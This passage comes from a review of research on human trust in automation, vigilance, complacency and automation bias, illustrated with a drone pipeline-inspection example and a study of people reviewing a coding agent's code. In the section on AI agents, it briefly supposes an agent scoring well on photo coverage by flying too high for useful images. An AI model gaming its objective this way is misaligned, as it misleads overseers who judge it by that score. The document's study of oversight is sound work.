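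The coefficients come from one simulated plant and inexperienced participants, so they should not be used to predict trust in a drone. With perfect performance and no faults, the equation settles at 11.4, above the scale's maximum of 10. It also treats the effects of good and bad performance as symmetrical, whereas Lee and See cite evidence that a machine's worst behaviour affects trust most and that a poor start has lasting effects. Raeth and Reising added danger and a longer memory to adapt the equation to combat pilots, but they tested their version on a simulated mission without any pilots. Lee and Moray had already found that a longer memory did not improve the fit to their own data.

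### When operators hand over control

An operator may think little of the automatic controller and still use it, because they think even less of their own skill. In a second study, from 1994, Lee and Moray explained the choice between manual and automatic control by the difference between trust and self-confidence. In outline, their model is:

share of control given to the machine now = a × earlier share + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias.

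The number a measures how far people stick with what they were already doing, b measures how strongly they respond to the difference, and the bias allows for people who prefer one kind of control whatever happens. According to Lee and See, the 1994 time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in reliance.

Suppose the drone operator rates their own flying at 7. After flight 2, their trust in the autopilot is 8.1, higher than their self-rating, so they are inclined to use it. After flight 3, trust falls to 5.1 and they are inclined to fly by hand, though habit may delay the switch. The equation for trust predicts a recovery to 8.0 on the next good flight regardless of who is flying, but an operator flying by hand learns nothing about the autopilot. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not fully recover after a repair. Two operators who start with nearly the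 same trust can therefore end up with one always using the autopilot and the other never using it.

People's self-confidence can be as poorly matched to their own ability as their trust can be to a machine's. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. To compare themselves accurately with the machine, such operators would need to see their own performance record as well as the machine's.

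### Trust that operators bring with them

Both of Lee and Moray's models concern people already using a machine. In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir also considered the trust people have before they use one, and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, including the task, the risk, the workload and the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first by reputation and then from use. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, call this the most detailed framework on how the field in which people use a machine may affect their trust in it.

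The layers need different remedies. A better display can change what operators learn about the drones, but it will not change their personalities, and it may not help when they have no time to read it. Choosing operators by disposition is risky, because a company that rejected trusting applicants might reject its best monitors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards machines detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more research.

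### Mental models and confident mistakes

An operator's mental model of a machine is their idea of its parts, the states it can be in, what each control does and what causes what. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who watched people use calculators and other devices, described such models in 1983 as incomplete, unstable and easily confused with models of similar devices. Some of the people he watched pressed a calculator's "clear" key several times because they were unsure what one press did.

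In later work, Norman explained why the gaps persist. Designers have their own model of the machine, but users can learn it only from the machine's appearance, behavior and instructions. Users fill in the rest from experience with other things. People who think a thermostat works like a tap expect a higher setting to heat a cold room faster, so they turn it up to 30 degrees. That prediction follows from their model but is false, because an ordinary heating system runs at the same rate until the room reaches the set temperature.

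Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in which an accurate mental model is the first stage, because it lets the operator understand and predict the system. This helps explain a finding Lee and See report: a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error did. If a drone always flies ten metres too low, for example, the operator can compensate by setting the altitude ten metres higher.

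A wrong mental model is hard to notice when most of its predictions are right. An operator may believe that the drones detect gas when they actually detect cold patches in the ground. In mild weather, either belief would lead the operator to expect the drones to find most leaks, so months of success won't correct the mistake. On a frosty morning, when all the ground is cold, the operator will expect the usual results and accept a "clear" verdict that means very little.

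### Trust defined by the operator's models

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, turn this idea into mathematics. They assume that a person is unsure which of several models describes the machine, and gives each a probability. The person also has an idea of how the task should be done, which sets the standard that the machine has to meet. Trust in the machine for that task rises with the person's estimate of the chance that it will meet the standard:

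P(success) = the sum, over all models, of P(success if the model is true) × P(the model is true).

Suppose the standard is finding a leak on a frosty morning. The operator gives the gas-sensor model a probability of 0.8 and the cold-patch model a probability of 0.2. The gas-sensor model predicts a 95 per cent chance of success in any weather, while the cold-patch model predicts 95 per cent in mild weather and 20 per cent in frost. The operator therefore estimates the chance of success as 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, but the real chance is 0.20 if the cold-patch model is true.

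In this framework, people revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Fifty leaks found in mild weather leave the probabilities unchanged because both models predict those successes equally well. But a single test can change them if the models predict different results. If the company plants a test leak on a frosty morning and the drones miss it, the probability of the gas-sensor model falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the estimate for the next frosty morning falls to 0.35.

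Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the person's estimate of the machine's chance of success equals its real chance, so an estimate of 0.35 would still be too high if the real chance were lower. They treat reliance as a separate step, in which the person weighs likely gains against losses. Abbass and colleagues' trust game involves the same weighing, but in Zahedi and colleagues' account the person also loses something by turning the machine down.

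In a test of part of the framework, 123 people recruited online rated their trust in a robot before and after watching a video of it moving blocks. Trust fell clearly when the robot failed to lift a heavy block. Trust rose when the robot reached the right block by a needlessly long route, apparently because it succeeded in the end. When the robot helped a rival instead of the participant's friend, the drop in trust was not statistically significant. The long-route result suggests that people can overlook a poor method when they see a robot succeed. However, the long route had no consequences for the viewers, so the result does not show that people who have to work with a robot would ignore how it does a task.

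### Ambiguity, conflict and very small risks

The framework reduces all of an operator's doubts to one probability, but the psychologist Michael Smithson points out that people treat different kinds of doubt differently. Most prefer a gamble with known odds to one with vague odds, even when the expected results are the same. They also dislike conflicting information more than vague information.

Smithson found that people prefer vague forecasts that agree to precise forecasts that disagree, even when the information is equivalent, and that they have less trust in sources that disagree. He thinks the same probably applies to signals from an autonomous system, though this is an extrapolation. If one program puts the chance of a leak in an image at 10 per cent and another puts it at 50, a designer might make operators more comfortable by having both report "between 10 and 50 per cent". But that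 would hide the disagreement, which may be the best sign that the image needs a closer look. A safer display would give the range and show whether it comes from a poor image or from conflicting analyses.

People also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, although they distinguish sharply between a tiny risk and none. Smithson therefore expects trust to increase little if a machine's failure rate drops from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. For a pipeline that processes 1,000 images a day, those rates mean about 37 errors a year and about four, and operators would probably find these yearly figures easier to use.

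The list of possible outcomes can influence operators' probability estimates, because people start by giving each listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust. An operator whose screen lists "clear" and "leak" would start from a one-in-two chance of a leak. If the designer splits "clear" into dry, wet and frosty ground, the starting estimate drops to one in four, even though the operator has no new evidence about the pipe. Showing the base rate next to the categories would give operators a better starting estimate.

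### Trust or reliance as the target

If accidents depend on what operators do, designers could ignore trust and aim directly for the right amount of reliance. Trust does not reliably predict reliance, since people use online services whose privacy policies they distrust. The number of terms also keeps growing. A systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024) lists appropriate trust, warranted trust, justified trust and appropriate reliance separately. Reliance is easier to observe than trust, and designers can compare it with the standard given by the checking rule.

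Lee and See reply that trust guides reliance where the machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. A company can order operators to review every flight plan near a power line, but it cannot write a rule for every unusual image. Trust also helps explain why operators behave as they do. One operator may approve every plan because she believes the drones never err, while another does so because she has no time to check the plans. The first operator needs to see the drones' error rate, whereas the second needs fewer drones to supervise.

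Both arguments can be right, because they answer different questions. Reliance is the better test of whether a design works, since higher trust is no benefit if operators miss more leaks. When operators rely on a system too much or too little, trust is one of the causes to investigate, along with workload, self-confidence and incentives.

### Do these theories apply to AI agents?

Lee and See wrote in 2004 that automation did not show intentions or "truly autonomous behavior", so its purpose was whatever its designers intended. That assumption is harder to make about an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Zahedi and colleagues object to models that equate trust with reliability, because an AI system may reach its goal by a method nobody can explain, or pursue goals the user does not share. An agent told to photograph as much pipe as possible might fly too high for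 the photographs to show any leaks. Its coverage score would be excellent, so an equation based on that score would predict growing trust.

Earlier theories also assume that a machine stays the same long enough for people to learn its faults. An agent that keeps learning, or that its supplier keeps updating, may change too quickly for that, so its past successes should count for less. It is also unclear how far distrust should spread from one task to others. Pumps in a pasteurising plant have separate controllers, but the same AI model may plan a flight, interpret the images and write the report, so an error in one task may or may not mean that the model is unreliable in the others.

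The comparison between trust and self-confidence should carry over better, because it concerns the operator more than the machine. But Erin Chiou, a co-author of the mental-model framework, and John Lee argued in 2021 that research on trust had often overlooked cooperation. An agent can ask for guidance when its instructions are unclear and change its plan based on the answer. Operators can learn from these exchanges whether the agent has understood the task, but Lee and Moray's equations have no term for such evidence.

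## Laboratory experiments on watching a reliable machine

Operators may watch a machine less because they trust it, or because they are unable to keep watching even when they want to. Laboratory experiments can separate these two causes because the experimenter controls how often something goes wrong and what else the operator has to do.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed German submarines that appeared as blips on their screens. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, which they had to report. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while other accounts give 12 per half-hour. Either way, at least 99 steps in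 100 needed no response.

People detected about 84 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and about 74 per cent in the second half-hour. Detection fell only slightly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a US report on tank crews, later studies found that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

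Mackworth's watchers still caught most signals after two hours, so Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch such a source for more than half an hour is too strong. But small losses add up over time. On a pipeline with two faults a day, a drop of ten percentage points in detection means about 73 more missed faults a year.

Mackworth also looked for ways to restore attention. A half-hour break after the first half-hour brought performance back to its starting level. In another version, people waited for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting made them perform worse, but they improved sharply after an hour, when the caller rang and urged them to try harder. Warning people in advance to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the benefit of the call to the interruption. They also describe a later experiment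 in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect sounds better than sights, and long signals better than brief ones. They also do worse when more harmless events occur each minute. Removing duplicate photographs might therefore help a drone operator find leaks, even if the leaks look no clearer.

### Why detection falls

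An operator can miss a signal for several reasons. A tired operator may be less able to tell a leak from intact pipe, which is a loss of sensitivity. The operator may instead require stronger evidence before reporting a leak, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. Or the operator may not be looking. Researchers can use false reports to help distinguish these causes.

Suppose an operator with a sensitivity of 2 starts the shift by reporting 84 per cent of faults and wrongly reporting a fault in 16 per cent of fault-free stretches. Each change in the table lowers the detection rate to 69 per cent.

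| Change during the shift | Faults reported | Sound stretches wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Criterion becomes stricter by half a standard deviation | 69% | 7% |
| Operator is not looking 18 per cent of the time | 69% | 13% |

Researchers have argued about these explanations since the early 1960s. Klein and Feltmate describe a review, co-written by a developer of this kind of analysis, that listed more than ten studies with no loss of sensitivity. It also listed several that did find a loss, most of which used a version of the clock test. Recent evidence favours the other two explanations, stricter criteria and lapses of attention. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that one analysis linked the decline to all three, but later studies using the same method confirmed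 only those two. The explanations are hard to separate when people make very few false reports, as they do in many of these experiments.

People who have just practised on frequent signals may expect too many at first, then demand more evidence as they learn how rare signals are, so a stricter criterion does not necessarily mean that their attention has failed. Demanding more evidence is the right response to a low base rate under the threshold formula that Douer and Meyer give, unless a miss is much worse than a false report. An operator who has become too strict needs to know how serious misses are, while a break is more likely to help one who has stopped looking.

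### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on pictures without one. Faults on the imaginary pipeline are rarer still, at one in 500.

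Some of these misses come from haste. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people who could correct their answers still missed many rare targets in harder images resembling baggage X-rays. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth having, but it won't help an operator who never noticed a leak.

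Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a stricter criterion, and several attempts to make people less strict failed. This is a problem for autonomous systems because a more reliable machine leaves fewer errors for the operator to find, so halving the machine's errors may reduce the number that get past the operator by less than half.

### Complacency when other work competes

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people an automatic system to rely on and other tasks to do, whereas Mackworth's participants had no such system and most had no other task. Participants who were not pilots flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing the fuel by hand while the system monitored the engines and corrected faults. They had to notice and correct any faults it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of faults. For others, it switched between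 these two rates every ten minutes.

People whose system varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent of the faults it missed, while people whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Without automation, participants found over 70 per cent of engine faults while doing the other tasks, so a system of constant reliability made them much worse at finding the faults it missed.

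When watching the engine system was their only task, people detected its failures very well, no matter how reliable it was. Mackworth's watchers also had only one task, but they missed a quarter of the signals. One likely reason for the difference is that a faulty engine reading stayed on the screen for several seconds, while the double step Mackworth's watchers were looking for was over in a moment, so a short lapse of attention was less likely to make people miss an engine failure. A drone operator whose images stay on the screen until dismissed has the same advantage.

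Moray's objection that missed faults do not prove complacency applies here, and researchers have since recorded where people look. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which participants who missed a machine's failures had looked at the relevant part of the screen less than those who caught them. Two other teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures there. Moving a display into view therefore does not ensure that the operator takes in what it shows.

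### Attention as a common cause

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people monitoring machines and automation bias in people receiving advice from them. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two share a cause, which is that people pay too little attention to the evidence that would reveal the machine's error.

When other work competes for attention and the machine seems reliable, the operator gives more attention to the manual tasks, which stop if neglected, and less to the automated task, which carries on. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator comes to believe that looking less is safe and looks even less. The result may be an omission error or a commission error. An operator may also look straight at an image without taking it in, which would explain why moving the display did not help.

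This account explains why both experts and beginners make these errors and why ordinary practice does not prevent them, because people who practice with a reliable machine mostly learn that it is right. The account is less clear about what counts as too little attention, and it explains little about operators who have no competing work.

Operators watching a reliable machine may think about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies which found that people's minds wander between 24 and 60 per cent of the time, and more during long, easy or monotonous tasks. In one of these studies, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler put pilots in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. When the automation did more and the pilots did not need to interact with it, they thought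 more about unrelated matters instead of using the free time to plan the flight.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees attention, which then wanders, but they acknowledge that mind wandering might come first. Either way, a company can't keep operators attentive just by reducing their workload, because operators with too little manual work are free to daydream, even though too much of it draws their attention away from the machine.

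### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure still has to deal with it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a simulated navigation task. Some worked alone, while others had an expert system, a rule-based program that gives advice or makes decisions. Depending on the group, the program recommended a route, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or made every decision itself. Then it failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

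People who had used the program took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand throughout. They also had poorer situation awareness, especially under full automation. They could still perceive the information on the screen, but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching the program make them. The sessions were too short for skills to fade, so the loss of practice that Bainbridge described does not explain the result.

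This can also happen to experienced people. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they watched recorded traffic without controlling it. A drone operator who only watches flights may therefore need time to understand the situation before taking the controls, as drivers do when they take over steering from an automated car.

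Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared ten ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a machine. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but people then recovered less well when it failed. Having the person and the machine generate options together worked worse than leaving that step to either one.

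Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 such experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014). They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within one stage. More automation improved performance when the machine worked normally and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the pipeline, this is the step from marking a cold patch to recommending that the operator close a valve.

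Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the machine fails. If a more automated design saves $50 per shift but makes each failure $20,000 more expensive, it saves money overall only if failures happen less than once in 400 shifts. A company that cannot accept a single bad failure, such as an explosion near a village, should not base the decision on average cost.

The trade-off may also weaken when operators know their work well. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find it among nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Trained crews have procedures and knowledge that a student in a one-hour experiment lacks. The meta-analysis therefore gives designers good reason to test how operators cope when a highly automated system fails, but they can't use it to predict reliably how badly a particular crew will do.

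### False alarms, misses and unreliable aids

If operators cannot watch continuously, an alarm can tell them when to look. In theory, false alarms should make people respond less to alarms, and missed faults should make them rely less on the alarm's silence. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students steered a marker on a screen and monitored a system for faults with the help of a diagnostic aid. Some had an aid prone to false alarms, while others had one prone to misses.

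An aid prone to misses mainly made students rely less on its silence. An aid prone to false alarms made them respond less to alarms and rely less on silence, and it hurt their overall performance more. False alarms can therefore do more damage than the theory predicts. This supports reducing false alarms, but only to a point if that means more misses, because a missed gas leak may be far worse than anything the students could lose.

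People also respond inefficiently to alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, responding to about half the alarms if half were real. If alarms look alike and checking one is worth the effort, then checking every one is. Someone who checks a random half of the alarms saves half the effort but misses half the real faults that the alarm detects.

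People can do worse with an unreliable diagnostic aid than with none. In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon put the threshold for this at about 70 per cent reliability. Zhang and colleagues give a range of 70 to 75 per cent. In their own experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, with one that was right 50 per cent of the time, and with no aid. Students took longer to give correct answers with the 50 per cent aid than with none, although they could have ignored it.

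This threshold is easy to misuse because the break-even point depends on the operator's own accuracy and on how well the operator can tell when to ignore the aid. Suppose an operator is right 80 per cent of the time alone and an aid is right 60 per cent of the time. If the operator follows the aid in one-third of cases, chosen without regard to which of them is right, the operator's accuracy falls to about 73 per cent. An operator who is right only 55 per cent of the time alone would gain from the same aid.

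Similar figures elsewhere in the literature have different meanings. Drnec and colleagues report that most people keep using automation that is wrong up to about 30 per cent of the time if its errors are predictable, and that the share of alarms that are real strongly affects behaviour only when it is below 75 per cent. People who keep using a system, or who respond to its alarms, do not necessarily perform better with it. An alarm can also be worth keeping even if it is usually false, as the failing-motor light was, with only about one real alarm in 54.

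### Overseeing a coding agent

Software agents now write whole pieces of code, which programmers review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent built into a program made for the study. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible failure in two, where a defect made the supplied checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

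One task was to calculate what an organisation's members owed. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39 per cent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed (79 per cent), and were only slightly more confident when they succeeded. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

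In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks of the agent's work, for example by trying an input of their own or asking the agent to look again. The table shows how the 43 failures happened.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
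| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not fix it | 4 |

In terms of the checking rule, these participants spent effort on a check that had almost no chance of finding the error. Telling them to check more would have helped less than showing them which requirements nobody had tested. Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

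Contrary to the researchers' expectation, a visible failure did not make participants more careful overall. They fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it. But timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of the 11 (9 per cent) that were separated from it by one correct task.

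The drop is striking, but the groups are very small. Twelve people performed the 24 tasks and six performed the 11, and one more success in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18 per cent. The overall figure of 40 per cent also implies one more success than these two groups contain. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, although the difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits the idea that one success can restore an operator's trust, but it cannot show how quickly caution usually fades.

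Participants improved between rounds, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. They had seen their first-round results by then, and one reported suspecting a trap because of them. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones. Every participant received the results, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of practice.

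The experiment suggests that a company would be misled if it monitored its programmers' activity to detect poor oversight. People who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who did not fix one. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs of success.

### What students and short sessions leave open

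The students and other novices in these experiments had less at stake than a pilot and knew less about the task, and both differences could make them worse at it. However, they saw far more failures than real operators do. In the 1993 flight simulation, even the better system missed two faults every ten minutes. In the coding experiment, two-thirds of the agent's first answers were defective. Someone who expects failures that often will probably watch more closely than an operator whose machine has worked for months. Because some of these differences could raise the miss rate and others could lower it, nobody can convert a laboratory miss rate into a rate for a control room.

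Once participants have seen a machine fail, they know that it can, so only the first failure resembles the surprise that a real operator faces. Each participant can therefore supply only one such result. Estimating to within ten percentage points the share of people who miss a first failure requires about 100 participants, and most of the experiments described here had far fewer.

Short sessions also can't show how skills fade over months or whether people eventually learn a sensible pattern of checking. They are better suited to comparing designs, because the same limitations affect every group. The results for the remedies below should be read as comparisons of this kind.

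### Remedies for failing attention

The simplest remedy is to give operators breaks. Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, and the short interruptions that Klein and Feltmate describe worked nearly as well. A pipeline company could have operators switch between reviewing images and other work every 20 to 30 minutes. The person taking over would need a short briefing, since they may know less about what the drones have been doing.

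Another remedy is to let operators experience failures during training. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might. The training reduced complacency, but some participants still followed wrong advice. Similarly, in vigilance studies, people who practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare.

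Companies should not make a working machine less reliable to keep its operators alert, even though Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests varying reliability. They can instead show operators how reliability already varies, for example by marking images taken in fog or frost, so that operators have a reason to look more closely at those images.

Returning a task to the person for a while has a similar effect. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation. After people had spent 40 minutes with an automatic engine monitor and detected few of its failures, some of them did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Returning the task only to those who were monitoring poorly also worked. But *Task partitioning effects in semi automated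 human machine system performance* (2014) warns that switching into and out of automation may reduce performance more than it improves it unless designers plan how operators make the switch. A drone operator should take over on a calm flight, when the other seven drones need little attention.

Planted test cases give operators more faults to find without making the machine worse. Airport screening equipment adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and later identifies them to the screener as tests. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. People also reported more targets that were not there, as a less strict criterion would lead them to do.

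The pipeline company could add 20 test images of artificial faults to the day's 1,000, which would raise the share of images with a fault from 0.2 to about 2.2 per cent. The test images should include some that the software has not flagged, because operators are most likely to miss faults there. They should also vary, or operators will learn to recognise the test images rather than leaks. The screen must identify each test image as a test before anyone sends out a crew.

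The tests would also measure how well each operator checks. An operator would see 400 artificial faults over 20 shifts. If the operator found 80 per cent of them, the company would know the detection rate for such images to within about four percentage points. Only about 40 real faults would appear in that time, and the company might never learn of the ones that everyone missed. At a minute each, the tests would take 20 minutes per shift, so the company should compare several testing rates and keep the lowest at which detection stays high.

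## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting machine advice

Many autonomous systems propose an action and wait for the operator to accept or reject it. The operator can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias causes the first error, and Parasuraman and Manzey trace this bias to the same lack of attention that causes complacency. Experiments on advice can show how the bias works in more detail, because researchers can ask people for their own answer first and then see how they change it after seeing the machine's.

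### Pilots and students with an automatic aid

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). On some simulated flights, the automation failed to report a problem or reported one that did not exist. Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, describes a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down on the message alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message was not enough evidence and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

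The pilots' own answers make it less likely that they acted on weak evidence because ignoring a real fire would be far worse than losing an engine. Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they "remembered" signs that had not been there. An operator's honest account of why they followed a machine may therefore be wrong, so a company that wants to know what the operator saw should record the screen.

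*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared how often people make the same mistakes with and without automation, which the pilot study could not do. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table is based on averages in Skitka's final report to NASA, which funded the work.

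| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | does not apply |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

(The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but its own averages imply 59.)

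The aid improved performance overall. With it, students averaged about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If a mistake on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The students left the gauges unwatched even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they believed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who estimated more failures made somewhat fewer errors, while those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the task made more.

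### Whether two people do better than one

Many companies add a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this practice in a study published in 2000, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

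Participants missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce and followed 54 per cent of its wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure, although two people who each missed 31 per cent of events independently would both miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time. The students in each pair relied on the same aid, so its failure to announce an event could mislead both at once. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

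The multiplication problems made the second student less attentive than a full-time monitor would be. Even so, a pipeline company should not assume that two reviewers will catch each other's errors if both see the software's flags. A second reviewer who saw the images without the flags would be more independent.

### Following a robot that had already failed

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the university on robot advice in an apparent emergency. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot pointed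 them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide them badly. The researchers tested other kinds of failure with more volunteers, bringing the total to 42. Those who saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down also followed it. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

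The result seems to contradict the theory that trust falls after a fault. But reliance can differ from trust, so the volunteers may have trusted the robot less and followed it anyway. They may also have treated navigation and evacuation as separate tasks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The experiment shows that people may still rely on a machine after it fails, but it can't show what share of people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

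### Counting reversed judgements

Someone who agrees with a machine's wrong answer may have reached it independently, so counting every wrong answer that matches the advice as automation bias exaggerates the effect. A better method is to record the person's own answer, show the advice and then record the final answer. If there are only two possible answers and the advice contradicts the first one, four results are possible, because the person can keep or change the answer and be right or wrong in either case.

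| | The advice is wrong | The advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches to the advice | Automation bias | Correct use |
| Person keeps their first answer | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this coding in an identification task with members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets.

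A bias rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose an operator judges 100 images and gets 80 right before seeing the software's answer. The software is wrong on ten of those 80, and the operator switches to its wrong answer on four. The bias rate is 4 per cent of all images, but 40 per cent of the cases in which the software could have misled the operator. A company can use the first figure to estimate how many such errors to expect with this software, while the second is more useful for comparing operators or designs.

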